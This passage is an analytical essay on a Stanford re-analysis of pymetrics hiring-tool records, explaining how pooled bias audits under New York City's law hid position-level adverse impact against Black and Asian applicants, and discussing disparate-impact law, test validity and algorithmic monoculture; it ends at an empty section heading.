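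This discretion also makes the published audits an unrepresentative sample of the tools in use. An employer that sees a poor ratio has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to its tool, or to stop using the tool. Either choice would make the published audits look better than hiring in the city as a whole. How often either happens is unknown.

The department could in principle find out which employers are exempt, but seems to have made little effort to. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement that called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether the city's 311 helpline was passing them on, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take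 Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department also admitted that it lacked technical expertise, yet did not consistently consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants don't see how the tool scored other people and may not know that the employer should have posted an audit.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff then went through the same companies and identified 17 potential violations. Some of these might turn out to have innocent explanations, but such a large difference on the same companies suggests that the department's review was missing things.

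The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026 after working at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects him to enforce rules more aggressively across the department's work, with more money and staff. More employers may therefore have to publish audits.

Those audits could still be pooled. The recommendations Nelson Mullins lists concern complaints, inspections and technical help, and none would require results for individual jobs. A May 2026 compilation of New York City's law still contains the 2023 rule, including the example calculation that uses data from multiple employers. Even if the department enforced that rule perfectly, an applicant could find an audit for every covered tool and still not know how the tool had treated people who applied for the same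 job.

A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools but doesn't require bias audits. Courts and the state's human rights commission may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer accused of discriminating in one job could then cite test results averaged over hundreds of other jobs, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give that average.

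## The Stanford re-analysis, position by position

The more individual jobs differ from their average, the more misleading that average can be. Bommasani and colleagues could measure these differences for pymetrics because the company gave them its records. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each record gives the score, recommendation, date, position and employer, and the applicant's race and sex if stated.

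Most applicants (84%) applied only once. The jobs were mainly white-collar, although the largest identified occupation was hand laborers and material movers, with about 13% of applications. Financial and investment analysts made up about 6%. Roughly half of the applications were for jobs with no occupation code, which limits conclusions about specific occupations.

The study's funding sources included the National Science Foundation and a Stanford fellowship, according to Stanford University. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication and have confidential information removed, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could also start fixing the problems at once and have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper describes none.

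The agreement also bars the researchers from sharing the data and requires them to delete it when their access ends, which was due to be on 31 December 2025. Their code is public, so other researchers can check the method, but they would need the company's cooperation to check the numbers.

### One pass and 82 failures

The researchers first merged all the applications, as a pooled audit does. They then tested each position separately, comparing each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate for that position. The last two columns show the number of positions with adverse impact before and after correcting for the number of tests.

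| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.46%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.80%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.62%) |

In the pooled data, the gap in selection rates between Black and White applicants is nearly six percentage points, with a z-score of about 41, so chance cannot explain it. The tool passes the pooled test only because the ratio of those rates does not breach the four-fifths rule.

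The "one in ten" figure for Black applicants is a share of the 772 positions the researchers could test. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The 82 positions with adverse impact are about 5% of all 1,746, but it is unknown how many of the untested positions would have failed. The paper doesn't explain why the number of testable positions differs between groups. Presumably some positions drew no Black applicants who stated their race.

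These 82 positions drew far more than a tenth of Black applications:

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to positions with adverse impact against the group | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Shortfall | 11,513 (7.45% of applications) | 29,320 (3.75% of applications) |

The affected positions are large, partly because disparities are easier to detect where more people apply. The 82 affected positions drew an average of almost 490 applications each from Black applicants, about three times as many as the other tested positions. Curry (2026), in *Stanford Study*, infers that the bias was concentrated in high-volume roles or in roles that attracted more Black and Asian candidates. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if small positions were just as biased but had too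 few applicants for the test to detect it.

The paper also reports that 23.3% of positions account for 80% of the affected Black applications. If this means 23.3% of the 82 positions, that is about 19.

Dividing the shortfall of 11,513 by 39,986 gives an average gap of 29 percentage points between Black applicants and the most-selected group in these positions. For Asian applicants, the average is 25 points. Even if the most-selected group had a selection rate of 100% in all 82 positions, a 29-point gap would mean an impact ratio of only 0.71 for Black applicants. At a more realistic rate of 65%, the ratio would be about 0.56. So the typical affected applicant was not in a position that narrowly missed the 0.8 threshold.

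### Correcting for hundreds of tests

A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 5% of the time. An auditor who runs 772 such tests should expect some positions to fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the standard stricter as the number of tests increases.

The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

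$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ positions with the smallest p-values then count as significant. With 772 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.00006 to meet its limit, and the hundredth smallest must be below about 0.0065, which corresponds to a z-score of around 2.7. On average, at most 5% of the positions counted as significant should be false alarms.

After the correction, 54 of the 136 positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants no longer do. The same is true of 28 of the 75 positions for Asian applicants and 40 of the 46 for Hispanic applicants, so there is little reliable evidence of a problem for Hispanic applicants.

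The corrected count is better for judging how widespread the problem was across the vendor's clients. But an employer with a single position faces only one test, and each of the 54 positions the correction removed had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z-score beyond 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

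The correction leaves one weakness in the z-test, which assumes that the auditor chose the two groups before looking at the results. Here, the comparison group is whichever one had the highest rate. In a position with 15 White, 12 Asian and 8 Hispanic applicants, the highest rate will be partly due to luck, which makes the gap between it and the other rates look more significant than it is. This probably matters for some of the smaller positions but is unlikely to matter for the large ones that account for most of the affected applications.

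The 82 positions may also come from a smaller number of faulty models. If one model screened applicants for five positions, a flaw in it could be counted five times. An appendix table lists the 82 as "biased models", but it must be counting positions, because the researchers ran 772 tests for Black applicants and the data covered only 555 pymetrics models.

### Why the paper also gives a ratio of 0.839

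Dividing the pooled Black selection rate by the pooled White rate gives 0.90, but the "aggregate impact ratio" in the paper's tables is 0.839 for Black applicants and 0.962 for White applicants. The White ratio could not come from a single pooled calculation, in which the most-selected group always has a ratio of exactly 1.

The 0.839 is an average of position-level ratios, and the most-selected group changes from position to position. An example with invented numbers shows the effect, assuming that each group sends the same number of applicants to both jobs:

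| | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Job 2 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Pooled | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 50/55, or 0.91. Within each job it is 50/60, or 0.83, because a different group has the highest rate in each. The average across the two jobs is therefore also 0.83. White applicants have a ratio of 1 in the first job and 0.83 in the second, an average of 0.92.

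The 0.839 figure therefore does not measure the gap between Black and White applicants. Dividing it by the White figure of 0.962 gives about 0.87, a rough estimate of how Black applicants fared against White applicants within positions. The estimate is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of positions.

Even 0.839 is above the threshold. A vendor could test every job separately, publish only the average of the results, and still pass.

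### Results by occupation and sex

Merging positions by occupation hides nearly as much as merging all of them. This table gives the average position-level ratio for each group, and the number of positions with adverse impact out of those tested, after the correction:

| Occupation | White ratio | Black ratio | Adverse to Black applicants | Asian ratio | Adverse to Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
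| Management | 0.956 | 0.873 | 5 of 34 | 0.897 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.979 | 0.834 | 16 of 115 | 0.876 | 10 of 140 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.990 | 0.809 | 8 of 48 | 0.847 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.986 | 0.646 | 2 of 8 | 0.790 | 1 of 10 |
| Legal | 0.859 | 0.821 | 2 of 11 | 0.816 | 1 of 12 |
| Sales | 0.951 | 0.937 | 2 of 64 | 0.874 | 1 of 68 |
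| Office and administrative support | 0.981 | 0.828 | 3 of 41 | 0.810 | 2 of 43 |
| Other occupations | 0.906 | 0.843 | 0 of 26 | 0.927 | 1 of 28 |
| No occupation code | 0.957 | 0.838 | 44 of 425 | 0.875 | 24 of 485 |

Only architecture and engineering has averages below 0.8, and these are based on at most ten positions. The evidence is stronger for computer and mathematical jobs, where one in six positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even though the average of 0.809 would pass. Sales jobs were much closer to parity for Black applicants. More than half of the 82 positions have no occupation code, so the table can't show where the problem was worst.

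The differences between men and women were small. The researchers found adverse impact against women in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and against men in one. The total shortfall for women was 1,218 applications, about a tenth of the shortfall for Black applicants, although women submitted more than five times as many applications.

When the researchers combined race and sex, 8.48% of positions showed adverse impact against Black women, 9.67% against Black men, 6.70% against Asian women, and 5.23% against Asian men. Bommasani and colleagues describe these disparities as similar to those for race alone, which is fair for the number of positions, but the shares of people affected are much higher. About 51% of Black women and 41% of Black men applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group, compared with 31% of Black applicants in the analysis by race alone.

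Some of that increase comes from the test itself, because splitting applicants by sex as well as race creates more and smaller groups, and the highest selection rate in a position then tends to be higher, partly by chance. White applicants' average ratios fall too, from 0.962 to 0.908 for women and 0.922 for men. The combined results are good evidence that the racial disparities affected both sexes, but weaker evidence that Black women faced an additional disadvantage.

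### Cancelling or dilution

The published tables provide little support for Bana's statement to Smith that a bias in favor of a group in warehouse jobs offsets a bias against it in finance jobs.

Disparities against Black applicants cancel out only if Black applicants come out well ahead of White applicants in other jobs. But only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after the correction, with a shortfall of 1,519, and only 17 did before it. The most-selected group in those positions may have been Asian or Hispanic, which would not offset a disparity against Black applicants elsewhere.

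Black applicants' average ratio is below White applicants' in every row of the table, so the occupations don't show biases in opposite directions. Warehouse work has no separate row and would fall under "other occupations", where Black applicants averaged 0.843 and White applicants 0.906. The White figure is lower than in most other rows, so other groups must have done better than White applicants in some of these jobs, but no position in that row showed adverse impact against White applicants.

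Dilution by roughly balanced positions is a simpler explanation, and the shortfall reported in the paper allows an estimate of its effect. Suppose the most-selected group had a selection rate of 58.3% in every position, and Black applicants matched it everywhere except in the 82 positions. The shortfall in those positions equals 7.45% of all Black applications, so the pooled Black rate would be about 50.9%. The impact ratio would then be 0.87, and the tool would pass comfortably without any cancelling.

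The actual selection rate for Black applicants was 52.5%, about 1.6 percentage points higher than this calculation predicts, or about 2,500 more recommendations. The difference could arise because Black applicants did better than White applicants in some jobs, or because they applied for jobs with higher selection rates for everyone. The calculation also assumes that White applicants had the highest selection rate in every job, which they did not. Advantages in some jobs may have partly offset disadvantages in others, but the result doesn't depend on this.

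For Asian applicants, the same calculation predicts a pooled rate of about 54.5%, but the actual rate was 53.3%. On these assumptions, the positions without adverse impact widened the pooled gap. Many of them probably had disparities against Asian applicants that were too small or too uncertain to count as adverse impact.

Black and White selection rates for each position would show whether the biases mostly cancelled out or were mostly diluted, but the paper doesn't list them. The distinction matters for fixing the tool. If the biases mostly cancelled out, the vendor would have faulty models favoring different groups across its whole business. Dilution seems much more likely, and it would mean the serious failures are in a limited number of positions. The vendor's pooled ratio would then improve whenever it signed up another client with a balanced model, even if it never fixed the faulty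 ones.

Bommasani and colleagues write on their project page that the adverse impact "gets washed out in aggregate". This phrase is better than the warehouse example because it fits either explanation.

### Missing race, other countries and small jobs

About 60% of the applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, because the count omits some applicants to the affected positions and other positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Their expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but their estimate of the share of positions affected could be too high or too low, because the positions they couldn't test might have been better or worse than the rest.

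Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask applicants about race, so much of the missing data may come from employers that didn't allow it. Pymetrics had earlier reported that, where it ran its survey, 85% of candidates answered on average. If that was also true of the tested positions, their ratios should be fairly reliable, and the main uncertainty is about employers that didn't allow the survey. If many applicants to the tested positions declined to answer, the ratios could be too high or too low. The paper doesn't give response rates by position.

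The second limit is where the applicants lived. Only 16% are known to have lived in the United States, while 54% gave no country. Of those who gave one, about 35% lived in the United States and 14% in India. London was the most common city. A quarter of the employers' accounts were in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 17% in the Asia-Pacific region.

Bana criticized earlier research, telling Smith that some of its positions were overseas and might not have been subject to US employment law. The same objection applies to her own data, most seriously to the Asian results. About 221,000 applicants lived in India, equivalent to 39% of all applicants who identified as Asian, though some of those in India may not have stated a race. If an employer recruited for London and Mumbai through a single position, a gap between White and Asian applicants could partly be a gap between applicants from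 two countries. The racial categories are also American, and the authors acknowledge that these categories may not suit people elsewhere.

The disparities are still real, and an employer in London or Singapore might well want to know about them. But the paper reports no separate results for US positions, so readers can't tell how many of the 82 positions, or the 47 for Asian applicants, the EEOC could have investigated. A table of US results would probably be the most useful addition to the paper.

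Excluding small positions has a more predictable effect, likely making the count of affected positions too low, at least for jobs like those tested. Each group's test left out at least half of the 1,746 positions, and it could easily miss a real disparity in the rest if only a few dozen applicants had stated their race.

The evidence is strong that some pymetrics models treated large numbers of Black and Asian applicants very differently from other groups. The proportion of jobs affected is much less certain, and the proportion among US jobs is unknown.

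### Errors in the coverage

The most common error is confusing applications with applicants. Stanford HAI wrote that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position with adverse impact against their group, but those figures are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are 31% and 19%, so the error understates the finding.

Stanford University's news story repeated the mistake, as did HCAMag, Curry, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms* (2026). The headline of Lichtenberg's article gets it wrong too, although the text is correct. The Emancipator's *AI screening tools favor white candidates and exclude Black and Asian candidates* (2026) also reported the combined shortfall of about 40,000 applications as 40,000 candidates. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, since some applied to more than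 one affected position.

HR Dive got the shares right but wrongly reported that the researchers "used one algorithm for all positions". They studied recommendations that pymetrics had already made with 555 models, 42 of which served more than one employer. Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the study, may have encouraged this misunderstanding by describing the monoculture to Stanford University as one "in which every algorithm is identical". The models shared a vendor, a set of games and a training method, but most were built for just one employer each.

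Stanford HAI gave the warehouse example as a hypothetical, but a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *史丹佛報告：AI徵才歧視非裔 恐陷「演算法單一文化」*, presented it as a result of the study. The report also said that nearly 26% of Black job seekers were trapped in a cycle of repeated rejection. That figure does not measure repeated rejection, which the researchers measured separately.

Stanford HAI's own claim that the study shows the tools "increase racial bias" is harder to defend than any of these. The researchers had no data on how the same employers chose applicants without pymetrics, so they can't say whether the tool increased bias. The closest comparison in the paper is an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. About 7% of the positions in that experiment showed discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names. Such names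 lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, according to the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*. Employers responded to roughly a quarter of the applications, so the impact ratio would have been around 0.92, and those companies would also have passed a pooled audit.

The experiment randomly varied the names on otherwise comparable applications, so it isolates how employers reacted to race, whereas the pymetrics scores reflect how real people, who differ from one another, played the games.

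The study's project page wrongly cites the 2021 Northeastern audit for the claim that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they studied the vendor's data as a whole. That audit examined the code of individual client projects and did not look at pooled results from real applicants. The description fits the vendor's own 2023 analysis much better.

### No public answer from the vendor

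Harver did not respond to the Financial Times or to Lichtenberg, and Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* reports that the program could not reach pymetrics. If the researchers followed the data agreement, the company had at least 30 days' notice of the paper's contents.

The company's silence leaves some questions that only it can answer. If it monitored its models after deployment, as it told the 2021 auditors, it should have records of whether it noticed the disparities in these 82 positions at the time and whether it withdrew the models. Bana told Marketplace that the company works to remove bias from its tool, although the study still found racial bias there.

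## Whether unequal recommendation rates amount to discrimination

HCAMag summarized the Stanford finding as tools passing bias audits "while still discriminating by race and role". Bommasani and colleagues claim less in their paper, writing that adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation and can count as evidence in a lawsuit, but "does not necessarily imply an employer's conduct is illegal". On their project page, they go further and call the results "unfair outcomes". The researchers did not have the evidence needed to show that the outcomes were either unlawful or unfair.

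### The steps of a disparate-impact case

A computer scientist and a law professor, Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe how such a case proceeds:

1. *Disparity.* The people suing show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice screens out one group disproportionately. Lawyers call this a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that the employer has to answer it.
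2. *Job-relatedness.* The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. *Alternative.* The people suing can still win if they identify a less discriminatory practice that would meet the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it. Very few cases succeed this way.

The Stanford study is evidence only about the disparity, as its authors acknowledge. They had no outside measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models picked people for the job. They also couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, so they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory one was available.

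A court would want more evidence even about the disparity. Watkins and Chen (2024) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the two sides can argue at length over the right comparison population, such as whether to compare Brooklyn's firefighters with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The comparison population is fairly easy to identify in the pymetrics data, which record who applied for each position. The people suing must also show that the practice caused the outcome, which is harder here because the researchers don't know whom the employers hired.

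Bommasani and colleagues argue that a disparity in a real job warrants scrutiny even if nobody yet knows its cause. The best reason is that rejected applicants can't find the cause on their own. The employer has the performance records, and the vendor has the scores and the models it discarded. If applicants first had to prove they were as good as the people the tool recommended, hardly any case could begin.

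Raghavan and Kim give another reason for starting with selection rates. If a company favored White staff in the past, its performance reviews may make White staff look like the best hires. A test that treats those reviews as accurate will miss the discrimination. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reviews, but it also flags employers with a good explanation, who then have to spend money giving it.

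### The four-fifths rule in court

Both pairs of critics stress that the four-fifths rule is not the legal test. An impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win a disparate-impact case. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and judges generally give more weight to statistical significance.

The 80% threshold was a compromise. Watkins and Chen trace it to California guidance from 1972 and quote an account of the meeting that produced it, where one camp wanted 70% and another 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one. Federal agencies later used the rule to decide which cases deserved attention, when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

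The rule can also exaggerate small gaps when an employer selects a small share of applicants. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

These criticisms give little reason to doubt the count of 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the disparity was statistically significant. And pymetrics recommended about 58% of applicants per position on average. At that rate, a ratio below 0.8 means a gap of at least 12 percentage points, and the average gap in the affected positions was 29 points.

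If anything, the critics' account of the law suggests the count is too low. Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which an employer met the four-fifths rule, but the court still accepted other statistical tests as sufficient for a prima facie case. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of 1,000 White applicants and 51% of 1,000 Black applicants for one job. The ratio is 0.85, so the Stanford team would not count the position. But the difference is about four standard errors, and a court might well ask the employer to explain it. The 10.62% therefore doesn't measure how many positions could lead to a lawsuit.

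Raghavan and Kim object more strongly to vendors using the rule as a target when they build models. A developer can keep removing features and retraining until a model passes, without understanding why the disparity arose or whether the model is any good. They also warn that a pass applies only to the data the developer used, which fits what happened with the pymetrics models.

### Whether the games predict job performance

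Industrial psychologists, who design and evaluate employment tests, focus instead on validity, meaning whether people with higher scores do the job better. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, point out that a random-number generator can quickly reduce a large pool of applicants without adverse impact, but can't identify capable staff. On this view, a small racial gap is a poor reason to buy a tool, and a large gap doesn't settle whether the tool is unfair.

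Psychologists disagree about how much explanation a prediction needs. Tippins and colleagues imagine a model that finds that coursework in theology predicts success in sales. Some psychologists would accept this if the correlation were reliable. Others want a reason connected to the work, partly because a relationship that nobody understands may not hold for other applicants or after the job changes. The pymetrics games at least have a theory behind them, since risk tolerance could plausibly matter to a financial analyst. The company would still have to show that a balloon-popping game measures the kind of risk tolerance that matters in the job.

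The selection rates in the Stanford data can't answer this. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants apply for a job and the tool recommends 360 and 650 of them, an impact ratio of 0.55. The table gives three invented versions of this case, with the percentage of each set of applicants who would do the job well if hired:

| | Black, recommended | Black, rejected | White, recommended | White, rejected |
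|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores predict equally well for both groups | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Scores predict nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Scores predict less well for Black applicants | 80% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

All three cases would look the same to the Stanford researchers. If the scores predict performance equally well for both groups, the employer has a good defence, unless someone can find a fairer tool that works as well. If the scores don't predict performance at all, the employer turned away 640 Black applicants for no benefit. In the bottom row, the tool is useful overall but rejects 384 Black applicants who would have done well, compared with 140 such White applicants. Raghavan and Kim call a difference in accuracy between groups *differential validity*. An employer can't fill in the "rejected" columns from its own records, because it never sees how the people it turned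 away would have performed.

The evidence pymetrics has published doesn't fill in those gaps either. In 2023 its researchers described training each model on 80% of a client's successful employees and checking whether it could identify the other 20%. This tests whether the model can identify the client's staff, but not whether it can tell good staff from bad. If everyone at a bank plays the games quickly, including its worst analysts, a model can pick out the bank's high performers by their speed even though speed doesn't distinguish them from their weaker colleagues. Comparing the scores of strong and weak employees in the same job would be a better test, and following new hires would be better still. The researchers acknowledged that the predictive validity of deployed models needed more study.

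The samples are also small. If a tenth of a client's 50 to 100 high performers were Black, a test of whether the model worked equally well for Black employees would depend on five to ten people.

Under the federal guidelines, agencies generally don't ask for evidence of validity if a test has no adverse impact. Tippins and colleagues note that in that case, even predictors unrelated to the job would not be unlawful in themselves. An employer that trusts a pooled audit may therefore conclude that it never has to show what the games measure. A position-level analysis that finds adverse impact removes the basis for that conclusion. In 2019, the federal office that oversees government contractors told them they would have to validate any AI-based selection procedure found to have an adverse impact.

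It is harder to say how demanding the job-relatedness defence would be in practice. Watkins and Chen quote a standard that sounds lenient, a "nexus between its hiring requirement and the employment goals". In criticizing older tests, the pymetrics researchers wrote that employers had long found it fairly easy to defend tests with large racial gaps. But those employers relied on decades of published validity studies, which a game-based model built for one client doesn't have.

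### Why the groups' scores might differ

A model that uses only data on how people play would recommend two groups at the same rate if they played the same way. So, chance aside, Black applicants to the 82 positions must have differed from the most-selected group in some aspect of play that affected the model's recommendations. Nobody has established why they played differently or whether the difference mattered for the job.

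Bommasani and colleagues relate their result to research on proxy discrimination, in which a model relies on variables that stand in for race. The 2021 auditors found that many features differed between racial groups, which makes proxy discrimination plausible. But a feature that is correlated with race can also measure something the job requires, and nobody can tell whether it does without performance data.

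Another plausible explanation is that the models reproduced the lack of diversity in clients' workforces. If a client's high performers are mostly White, and White people tend to play a game differently for reasons unrelated to work, the model may learn to reward the way they play. This could happen together with proxy discrimination and would explain why the model favors that way of playing. The pymetrics researchers warned against treating past performance ratings as objective, because supervisors may be prejudiced. Their warning also applies to the ratings that clients use to choose high performers for pymetrics. Comparing the racial mix of each client's high performers with the resulting model's impact ratio would help check this explanation, but the Stanford paper does not include that comparison.

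Some possible causes are more ordinary. Tippins and colleagues mention unresolved problems in comparing scores from phones and desktop computers, and in dealing with distracted test takers. If Black applicants more often played on a phone in a noisy place, their scores could differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Recruitment also matters, because an employer that advertises widely to Black jobseekers may draw applicants who resemble its current staff less closely, and so have a worse impact ratio than an employer that doesn't.

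Because many models served more than one position, the existing data could help identify the cause of adverse impact. If a model showed adverse impact in every position it served, the model would be the likely cause, whereas adverse impact in only one position would more likely be due to who applied there. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

Running the same people through every model would be even better, because it would remove differences between applicant pools. Pymetrics did this for another part of the study with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and returned usable results for 939. Only 3.6% of all applicants identified as Black, so a random sample of that size would include about 34 Black applicants, too few for a reliable comparison by race. A larger sample would solve this, but the researchers would need the company's help again.

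### Fairer models and older tests

The search for a less discriminatory alternative could start with the models pymetrics discarded. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in their racial disparities. If pymetrics kept the results of its search for each client's model, those results might include a fairer model that it didn't choose.

The two sides would probably still disagree about whether such a model met the employer's needs. The fairer model that the 2021 auditors trained recognized fewer of the client's high performers. It is unclear whether a court would accept that loss, especially without evidence that recognizing them had much to do with performance at work. The model would also have to be fairer for the people who actually applied.

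The company's researchers preferred to compare their tool with the tests it might replace. The researchers considered an unaided recruiter the wrong benchmark because many large employers used standardized tests long before AI. They cited a 2008 review of the average gaps between Black and White test takers, measured in standard deviations. The first two rows below are their figures. The other two are estimates from the Stanford results, assuming scores follow bell curves of the same width.

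| | Gap in standard deviations | Black applicants who pass if 50% of the comparison group does | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.99 | 16% | 0.32 |
| Work sample tests | 0.52 | 30% | 0.60 |
| pymetrics, all positions pooled | 0.15 | 44% | 0.88 |
| pymetrics, the 82 affected positions | 0.74 | 23% | 0.46 |

The figure of 0.74 is the smallest average gap that could produce a 29-point difference in selection rates. It compares Black applicants with whichever group the tool selected most, while the other rows compare them with White people.

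The tool's average results give the vendor a strong case. If employers had screened all these applicants with cognitive tests, many more Black applicants would probably have failed. But about a quarter of Black applications went to the 82 positions, where the gap was larger than the average gap for work samples. This comparison is somewhat unfair to pymetrics, because it compares the tool's worst positions with the average for other tests, which must also have bad cases. Still, applicants to those positions got little benefit from the tool's good average.

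A smaller gap is also an advantage only if the scores predict something, as the random-number generator shows. Defenders of cognitive tests claim that the tests predict job performance unusually well, and the traditional estimate of the correlation is 0.51. The pymetrics researchers cited a 2021 re-analysis which found that this estimate could be as much as 70% too high, so the true correlation may be closer to 0.3. This weakens the case for the older tests but doesn't show that the games do better. The researchers also acknowledged that different people had taken the games and the cognitive tests. It would be much fairer to give the same applicants both and follow the ones who were hired.

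### Comparison with human hiring

In the earlier experiment with fictitious résumés, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The Stanford study's 10.62% measures something different, so the higher figure does not show that the software is worse than people.

The experimenters changed the names on comparable applications and so measured something close to unequal treatment, while the Stanford team measured unequal effects. The 10.62% also counts only positions below the four-fifths threshold.

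The two methods can give different results for the same screening process. Changing the name on a pymetrics application would not change the score, because the models score only gameplay, so an experiment that varied names would find no discrimination in any of the tool's positions. Recruiters who ignored names could still show adverse impact among real applicants, for example by favoring graduates of universities with few Black students. Nobody has calculated what share of positions screened by people would fail the Stanford test. It could easily be higher than 10.62%.

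Some of the 108 companies in the experiment probably used screening software of their own, so the callbacks don't measure human judgment alone. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, whereas the pymetrics positions ranged up to director and included many abroad.

Researchers can compare people and software more easily when they control how good the candidates are. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a team from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave language models a hiring game that people had played in an earlier study. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups and were all equally likely to succeed in any job, so the researchers could be sure that a preference for one group was a mistake. People who hired a member of one group, the Tufa, as a doctor and got bad feedback tended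 not to hire another Tufa as a doctor. The language models were even more likely to form such biases. This result doesn't carry over to the pymetrics models, which work differently and don't learn from each hire. The Stanford team also had no way of knowing whether a preference for one group in pymetrics's recommendations was a mistake.

In practice, most employers would choose between recruiters with a tool and recruiters without one. Bommasani and colleagues cite conflicting research on how the two compare. Some studies found that following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates, while another found that people discriminated more with such recommendations than without them.

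## Rejection by every employer that uses the same vendor

An applicant turned down by one employer may not get a fresh chance at another that screens with the same vendor's software. Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic rejection* for cases where the tool turns someone down for every position they applied to. They looked for it among the roughly 534,000 people in the pymetrics data who had applied more than once. They report the rates for all applicants together, so readers can't tell whether Black or Asian applicants faced systemic rejection more often, though the racial disparities in individual positions make that plausible.

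### Where the idea of a monoculture came from

The first formal model of algorithmic monoculture was about harm to employers. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each want to hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than the recruiters' rankings, but if both firms buy it, they get the same one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

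Under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to buy the ranking and still end up with worse hires than if both had relied on recruiters. The loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm takes the runner-up on a list that may be wrong instead of getting its own recruiters' independent opinion of everyone who is left. That opinion is worth more than the ranking's extra accuracy if the ranking is only slightly more accurate than the recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention the worry that some applicants could be "locked out of the market", but they treat it as a separate problem.

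*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term "monoculture" from identical algorithms to similar ones, such as models trained on the same data, and proposed that systems with shared components would tend to fail the same people. In experiments on three standard datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task. In theory, then, an applicant is more likely to be rejected repeatedly when employers use the same vendor, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

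The 2022 paper also gives two reasons for caution. Employers often agreed about applicants long before they used algorithms, because they wanted similar people or shared prejudices. And an employer can be right to reject someone every other employer rejects, such as a would-be lawyer who hasn't passed the bar exam.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in several kinds of machine learning already in use, and it mostly persisted as the models improved. In a comparison with dermatologists, the doctors' errors partly predicted how the models did as a group. Some cases seem to be hard for both doctors and models, which matters when interpreting the hiring results.

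### What independent decisions would produce

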